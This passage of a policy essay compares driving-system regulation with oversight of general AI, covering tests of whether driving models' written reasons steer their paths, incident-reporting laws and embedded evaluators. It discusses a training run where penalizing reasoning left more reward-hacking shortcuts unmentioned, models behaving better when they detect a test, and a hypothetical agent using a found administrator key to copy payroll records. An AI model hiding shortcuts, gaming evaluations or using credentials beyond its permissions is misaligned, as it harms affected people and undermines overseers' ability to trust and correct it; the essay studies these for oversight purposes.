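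Alpamayo 1.5 followed in 2026, with further reinforcement learning. Other recent designs change the reasoning step. Counterfactual VLA proposes a manoeuvre, predicts whether it would be unsafe and, if so, corrects it before planning the path. FSDrive generates pictures of the next few seconds instead of writing sentences. AdaThinkDrive saves time by writing out its reasoning only when a scene seems to need it. An investigator could therefore have no written reasoning for a crash in which the network missed a pedestrian and treated the street as easy.

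### How to test a written reason

Engineers can test the model's written reason by editing it, keeping the scene the same, and seeing whether the path changes. They can also change the scene, let the model write a new reason, and check whether the reason and the path both change to match.

The table shows such a test for two models, in 200 scenes where each had written that it would slow for a pedestrian. All the figures are invented. A path counts as changed if it moves by at least half a metre.

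| Change | Paths changed, model A | Paths changed, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Put the model's own reason back unedited | 0 | 0 |
| Reword the reason but keep its meaning | 8 | 10 |
| Delete the reason | 70 | 12 |
| Replace the reason with "the road is clear" | 124 | 14 |
| Erase the pedestrian from the images | 150 (new reason omits her in 190) | 156 (new reason omits her in 188) |
| Erase a parked car that the reason did not mention | 6 | 58 |

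Rewording the reason shows how much the path moves when only the phrasing changes, so engineers should subtract that effect from the effect of a false reason. For model A, the false reason changed 116 more paths than rewording did, or 58% of the total. For model B, it changed only four more, or 2%, so the text has almost no influence on how that model drives.

Model B's reasons were still partly accurate. Erasing the pedestrian changed the model's path in 156 scenes, so the text correctly named her as a cause in most scenes. But the text left out the parked car, which also mattered in up to 58 scenes. A defect investigator wants to know what made the vehicle act, whether or not the text played any part, so changing the scene is more informative than editing the text. The edits matter more to anyone who hopes to control the vehicle through its reasoning, for instance by blocking a path when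 the reason looks wrong.

### Agreement without influence

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) ran both kinds of comparison in the driving simulator CARLA for *VLADriveBench*. They first checked whether each model's stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down matched what the car did. ORION, a research model that answers three rounds of questions before planning, matched in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance. Alpamayo 1.5 matched in only 13% of cases when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car. Much of the mismatch arose because the text still called for slowing when the car was already barely moving.

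Replacing the text reversed the ranking. A passage that had accompanied braking in ORION, when inserted throughout another drive, shortened the predicted path by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. Shuffling the same words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's path reacted to the text but not to its meaning, so the high agreement must have come mostly from both outputs responding to the same scene.

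Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car made it brake, and text about accelerating made it plan to go slightly further. After 5.9 seconds of false text about a car, it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models on recordings of real driving. They rewrote the stated decision, changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example, and measured the average distance between the old and new paths. In the table, the effect of harmless rewording has been subtracted from the figures for edited text.

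| | Decision rewritten | Reason deleted | Cameras blanked | Path went to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA writes its reasoning before choosing from a fixed set of movements. It went to the side stated in that reasoning in 89% of cases on one dataset and in 187 of 202 cases on a second. But on the second dataset, inserting a decision from an unrelated scene moved its path only about a centimetre more than rewording the text did. As with ORION, missing text changed its output more than false text did.

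Both Alpamayo models went to the side they had named about half the time, no better than chance. The measurement may understate how often they did so, because Manalu and colleagues used the car's sideways position at the end of its path. A car that nudges left around a truck may be back in its lane by then, and on a road that bends right it would end up on the right anyway. Measuring movement relative to the lane would have made the result more convincing.

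Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving, because even the strongest edit had a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But that is a demanding comparison, since blanking the cameras removes nearly everything the car uses to plan. The same edit moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres, which could determine whether a car hits someone.

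Deleting the reason Alpamayo 1.5 had written changed its path no more than rewording the reason did, but reversing the reason changed the path considerably. Without the text, the images were apparently enough to produce the same path. This resembles the case of the two arsonists in section 7, where removing either cause alone changes nothing. An investigator who only deleted the text would wrongly conclude that it could not affect the car.

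In *CausalDriveBench*, contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's path unchanged, which seems to conflict with the other results, but that experiment covered a single scene. Nguyen and colleagues tested the model in a simulator whose images differ from its training data. This probably made the model rely more on text, and they treat their measurements as upper limits. The text may therefore matter most when the images give the network little information, such as on a dark street at dusk.

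Results were more encouraging when Manalu and colleagues changed the scene. After they erased an object cited in a model's reason, the new reason did not mention it in any of the cases they examined. However, the path did not always match the new reason. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's stated manoeuvre changed from a nudge right to a nudge left, but the path stayed about the same.

Answering questions about causes correctly does not make a model drive accordingly either. *CausalDriveBench* asked 13 models which objects mattered and what would happen if a scene changed. Their accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the error in their planned paths. Alpamayo 1.5 planned some of the more accurate paths but answered only 37% of the questions correctly, which is worse than random guessing and 34 percentage points below the general-purpose model it was paired with.

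### Text that steers can also cause a crash

A reason that influences the car's path is more useful as an explanation, but errors in the text can then affect braking. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and told Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road. Without the false text, it always stopped. When a stopped car blocked the lane instead, the false text had no effect, presumably because the stopped car was prominent in the images.

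Models also produce false text on their own. In the scenarios with pedestrians, ORION described things that were not there 60% to 72% of the time, compared with 3% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. On one empty suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist and got stuck in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time.

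An approval authority should treat reasoning text that steers the car as part of the driving system, and expect the safety case to cover errors in that text. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies a partial safeguard, a monitor that checks during the drive whether Alpamayo 1.5's text and path agree. Such a monitor could detect when the text says the car will stop but the path continues. It would not detect a pedestrian missing from both the text and the path, because the two would still agree.

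### Training the words

Developers can make a model's reasons look better by rewarding them in training, but this may not make them more faithful. A result from outside driving shows how this can go wrong. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a language model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not work.

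The figures come from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the terms it used, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate.

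This was a small run, not part of any released model, and it tested a penalty on text, whereas NVIDIA rewarded agreement between text and path. But a developer can raise agreement either by making the path follow the words or by making the words describe whatever path the network was going to take. The second would make the text more accurate without giving it more influence over the path. The evidence from Alpamayo is fairly reassuring on this point. Nguyen and colleagues found that text had three to five times as much effect on version 1.5 as on the released version of R1, which had not gone through reinforcement learning. They credit reinforcement learning for the difference, although version 1.5 also had more training data and, by their account, a stronger base model.

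*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) directly rewards a driving planner for faithfulness, as judged by a second model. The planner could learn to satisfy the judge without being faithful. Developers who train this way should test the planner with edits and scene changes that were not used in the reward.

### What a regulator could do with the text

The rules described in earlier sections do not require a driving model to write reasons, but written reasons could seem to meet some of their requirements. If NHTSA asked a company to explain a decision, as it asked Waymo, a company with a model like Alpamayo could send the sentence from its log. NVIDIA lists readable reasons and safety checks during the drive among the advantages of its approach, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also calls interpretability a clear advantage of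 such models.

The text could help an investigator choose where to start. In the hypothetical crash from section 1, if the log for the 1.2 seconds before braking contained "keep speed since the lane is clear", investigators would first examine whether the network had detected the pedestrian. If it contained "keep speed since the pedestrian is waiting", they would start with the network's predictions. Storing the text would take almost no memory.

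But the same sentence could mislead them if they treated it as the answer. A model that writes one sentence per decision has to leave things out, so a sentence that omitted the pedestrian would not prove that the model had missed her. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned a crossing pedestrian within 10 metres only 62% of the time, partly because some of the pedestrians were no longer in its way. The text can also change quickly. Nguyen and colleagues saw the Alpamayo models switch between turning left and turning right from one step to the next. Alpamayo-R1 needs about a tenth of a second per decision, so it could produce a dozen reasons in the 1.2 seconds, and a company under investigation could quote whichever one suited it.

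Critics worry that fluent text invites more trust than it deserves. The studies above tested models, not readers, so they do not measure how often an official or a passenger would be misled. They do show that a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the stated reasons influenced the driving, since ORION's reasons agreed well with its driving even though their meaning had no effect on it.

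A regulator could reasonably accept written reasons as a lead, but not as a root cause until the developer has replayed the event and checked whether the text changes along with the path. The developer should also report how the same version of the model performs when engineers edit its reasons, with separate results for dark streets, and disclose whether training rewarded or penalised the text.

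## What driving regulation suggests for oversight of general AI

Some developers build their driving models on language models, which are better known for tasks such as drafting contracts and writing software. These general-purpose models can also act as agents that operate a computer for hours with little supervision. Lawmakers started regulating general-purpose models only recently and, like vehicle regulators, have to oversee trained networks.

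### Laws for general-purpose models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

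New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, and a new state office can require follow-up reports.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and also has a 72-hour deadline. It also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers, which no other state does. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar apart from the audit.

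The EU's AI Act, whose high-risk duties mostly do not apply to vehicles, sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The documentation must cover "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". This requirement resembles the vehicle rule on how each input variable affects behaviour, but the developer of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can describe their relevance only in general terms.

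| | Automated vehicles | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety argument before release | An authority assesses the safety case under Regulation No. 185 | Developers publish frameworks and summaries of risk assessments; no authority has to approve them |
| Event logging | Regulation No. 185 fixes the events, readings and images to store | SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models do not require event logs |
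| Incident reports | Five days for serious crashes in the United States | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, "without undue delay" in the EU |
| Outside inspection | Audits and vehicle tests before approval; binding information requests from NHTSA | Illinois audits from 2028; the European Commission can evaluate models itself |
| Updates | Software identification numbers, and new approval for changes that affect the old one | In California, a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model |

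### Where the vehicle rules go further

A carmaker has to convince an authority that its system is safe, while an AI developer has to publish its safety framework. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the Illinois audit will check only whether the developer complies with its own framework, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak one.

A stricter audit would need firmer claims to check, such as the robotaxi company's failure rate in section 2. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verification because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could confirm or refute. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them.

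Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Vehicle regulators also face dangers before release. The car that killed Elaine Herzberg was a test vehicle. For AI, California partly addresses these earlier dangers by requiring large AI developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models, by default every three months.

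The incident thresholds differ even more. Companies must report a US crash involving an automated driving system if it is likely to cause more than $1,000 of property damage. Under SB 53, property damage alone counts only if it exceeds $1 billion. The law also covers death or injury resulting from model theft, tampering or loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A regulator that receives only such reports will rarely see the small failures that reveal a pattern.

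California's form has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the model was in internal use. The insurance publisher IRMI lists the same four items for New York. Neither California's form nor NHTSA's crash form has a field for the cause, but NHTSA does require the software version. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a root cause analysis among the contents of a serious incident report.

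The rules are lightest for updates. A general AI developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, so the developer sets its own threshold. Vehicle manufacturers also judge some of their own updates, but the authority that granted the approval can check those judgments.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Instead, it shows the evidence to outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. The first was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes the terms in detail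 in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms.

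| | Staff and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team, except customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto a report, but can remove defined kinds of information and decides what falls under them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant data, monitoring records and some staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
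| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will analyse the internal signals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

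Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

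Early results suggest that even limited access is useful. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither. The review agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July. But according to 春夏冬, it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training. That justification no longer holds once a more capable version arrives. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

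Outsiders still cannot check the evaluators' work. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in a METR report on how much AI accelerates the company's research. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined to supply the redacted information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The EU's vehicle rules handle secrecy better, because the manufacturer keeps the hazard analysis confidential but a public authority has a right to inspect it.

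### Practices that would carry over

Recorder rules specify in advance what a vehicle must store, when no one yet knows which evidence will count against the manufacturer. A similar rule for AI agents could cover the instructions, the files and web pages the agent read, its commands, the accounts it used, its written reasoning and any alerts from monitoring software. Text takes up little space, with a session of a million tokens (word fragments) needing about 4 megabytes, far less than a few seconds of a car's camera input. Privacy is a more serious objection than storage, since these logs contain people's letters, medical questions and business secrets. Deleting most logs after a fixed period and keeping those linked to a defined event would limit the intrusion.

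An investigator also needs the model that was running. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years, but not the models those documents describe. A developer may retire a model within months and change its hidden instructions or safety filters even more often. A useful record would identify the model, instructions and filters in use, and the developer would have to keep the corresponding files for several years.

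Vehicle companies have to report an airbag deployment without first deciding who was at fault. For an AI agent, comparable events might include using a credential that nobody issued to it, switching off a log, or connecting to a computer that isn't on its permitted list. Software can detect many of these events without anyone judging what the model was trying to do. Developers would object that a popular agent might produce thousands of trivial reports, so they could report minor events as periodic totals, alongside the number of tasks the agent performed, and report the rest individually.

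Finally, investigators need independent access to evidence, because a developer's account may leave out the most important fact, as Cruise's did. Embedded evaluators provide some of this access, but they work under contracts the company negotiated. An agency with a power like NHTSA's could demand logs after an incident whether or not the company welcomed the investigation. The European Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models, including through access to source code, is the closest equivalent in the laws compared here.

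### A crash and a misused credential

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a sales report that fails every night. The agent finds an administrator's key, a kind of password for software, in an old configuration file. It uses the key to open a payroll database, repairs the report and leaves a copy of 40,000 salary records in a shared folder. An employee notices the copy 23 days later.

When the car in section 1 hit the pedestrian, it was immediately clear that something had gone wrong, and when. No comparable event marked the agent's use of the key. If the company deletes its logs after 14 days, the evidence will be gone nine days before anyone looks for it. The database's own log may show the administrator as the user, because the agent used his key. But if the agent's logs survive, investigators could reconstruct its actions better than the car's, because the logs list every command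 in order.

The cause is as uncertain as it was for the late braking. Perhaps the file contained the note "use this key for maintenance", and the model treated it as permission. Perhaps training had rewarded finished tasks so strongly that the model used any key that worked. Or the model may have represented the restriction internally but used the key anyway. The company could fix the first problem by deleting the note, but the others would require changes to the model or its permissions.

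Engineers could try a counterfactual replay. They would need the same model and instructions, along with the files and databases as they stood 23 days earlier. If the agent had also used live websites, some of those pages would have changed. Suppose the engineers manage to restore everything, and the agent misuses the key in 12 of 200 identical runs, or 6%. If they had tried only 20 runs, the probability of seeing no misuse at all would have been

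$$0.94^{20} \approx 0.29$$

so they could easily have concluded that the failure was not reproducible. They then delete the note, and misuse falls to 2 runs in 200. The note was probably a contributing cause, but the two remaining cases show that it was not necessary.

The agent may also recognise the replay as a test. Apollo Research lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limitations of testing finished models. A driving network may react oddly to rendered images, but engineers can measure that error by comparing its responses to rendered and real images. It is harder to correct for a model that behaves better whenever it detects a test.

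This task has a human benchmark, since a competent and careful administrator would ask before using someone else's key. But nobody can supply a careful human's failure rate for everything a general model does, from tutoring children to writing code for a power station. Because its uses are so broad, the model also has no operational design domain. A robotaxi company can exclude snow, but the developer of a general model often does not know what its customers will ask for.

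A customer could restrict a general AI agent to three tools and a single database. That deployment would have defined limits, a human baseline for comparison and a manageable list of forbidden actions. Rules like those for autonomous vehicles therefore suit particular deployments better than they suit the underlying model, and a regulator might begin with agents that control money, medical records or infrastructure.

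### Explanation or behavioural evidence

Those who want high-stakes systems to be explainable can point to the limits of testing. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, they support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 (section 2). An agent that performs 10 million tasks a day could meet that standard and still fail up to 10,000 times daily. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once a day would take about 30 million trials without a failure, all representative of real use. An explanation of how the model makes a decision, such as whether it may use a credential, could cover situations that nobody tested.

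Explanations also matter when a model can recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it. Good results could then reflect that recognition, and investigators may need evidence from inside the network to find out. Supporters of behavioural evidence often cite medicines such as lithium, which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials show that it helps. The comparison does not extend to such a model, because a drug has the same effect whether or not it is part of a trial.

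The first argument against a general explanation requirement is that developers may be unable to meet it. Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and in Google's accidental experiment, penalizing written reasoning left more shortcuts unmentioned. If the law required an explanation before release, companies could therefore submit the kind of convincing but mistaken account described in section 6. Continuous monitoring and tight permissions can prevent harm even when no one can explain how the network works. For example, an agent that never receives the payroll key cannot misuse it.

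Monitoring, however, works only if the monitor catches the harmful action in time. Behavioural evidence, restricted permissions and a duty to investigate serious failures experimentally are a reasonable combination for most deployments. But investigating afterwards would be of little use if a system's first serious failure could be catastrophic. If neither tests nor internal evidence can support the safety claim, the regulator should limit what the system may do rather than accept a weaker explanation.

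### How far the vehicle precedent reaches

Governments that often disagree have adopted vehicle rules that allow learned driving policies on public roads without requiring a causal explanation of each decision. Vehicle regulators have long experience with dangerous machines, and they evidently consider a safety case, physical tests and monitoring enough to grant approval. Their rules also show that regulators can impose strict duties on a neural network's developer without first establishing how the network works.

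Driving regulation does not show that relying on behaviour is safe enough. Regulation No. 185 has yet to take effect, so nobody can compare predictions made under it with crash records. Regulators may also have relied on behaviour partly because they had no alternative. Waymo's school-bus recall showed that noticing dangerous behaviour does not guarantee that the first repair will end it.

Vehicle regulators can also learn from failures that each do limited harm. If a robotaxi fleet shares a fault, it will usually have near-misses and minor collisions before it kills many people, and an authority can restrict the fleet before then. There may be similar warnings when an AI agent mishandles spreadsheets, but there may be none before a model helps someone make a biological weapon, so the vehicle rules are a poor precedent for relying on monitoring to manage that risk.
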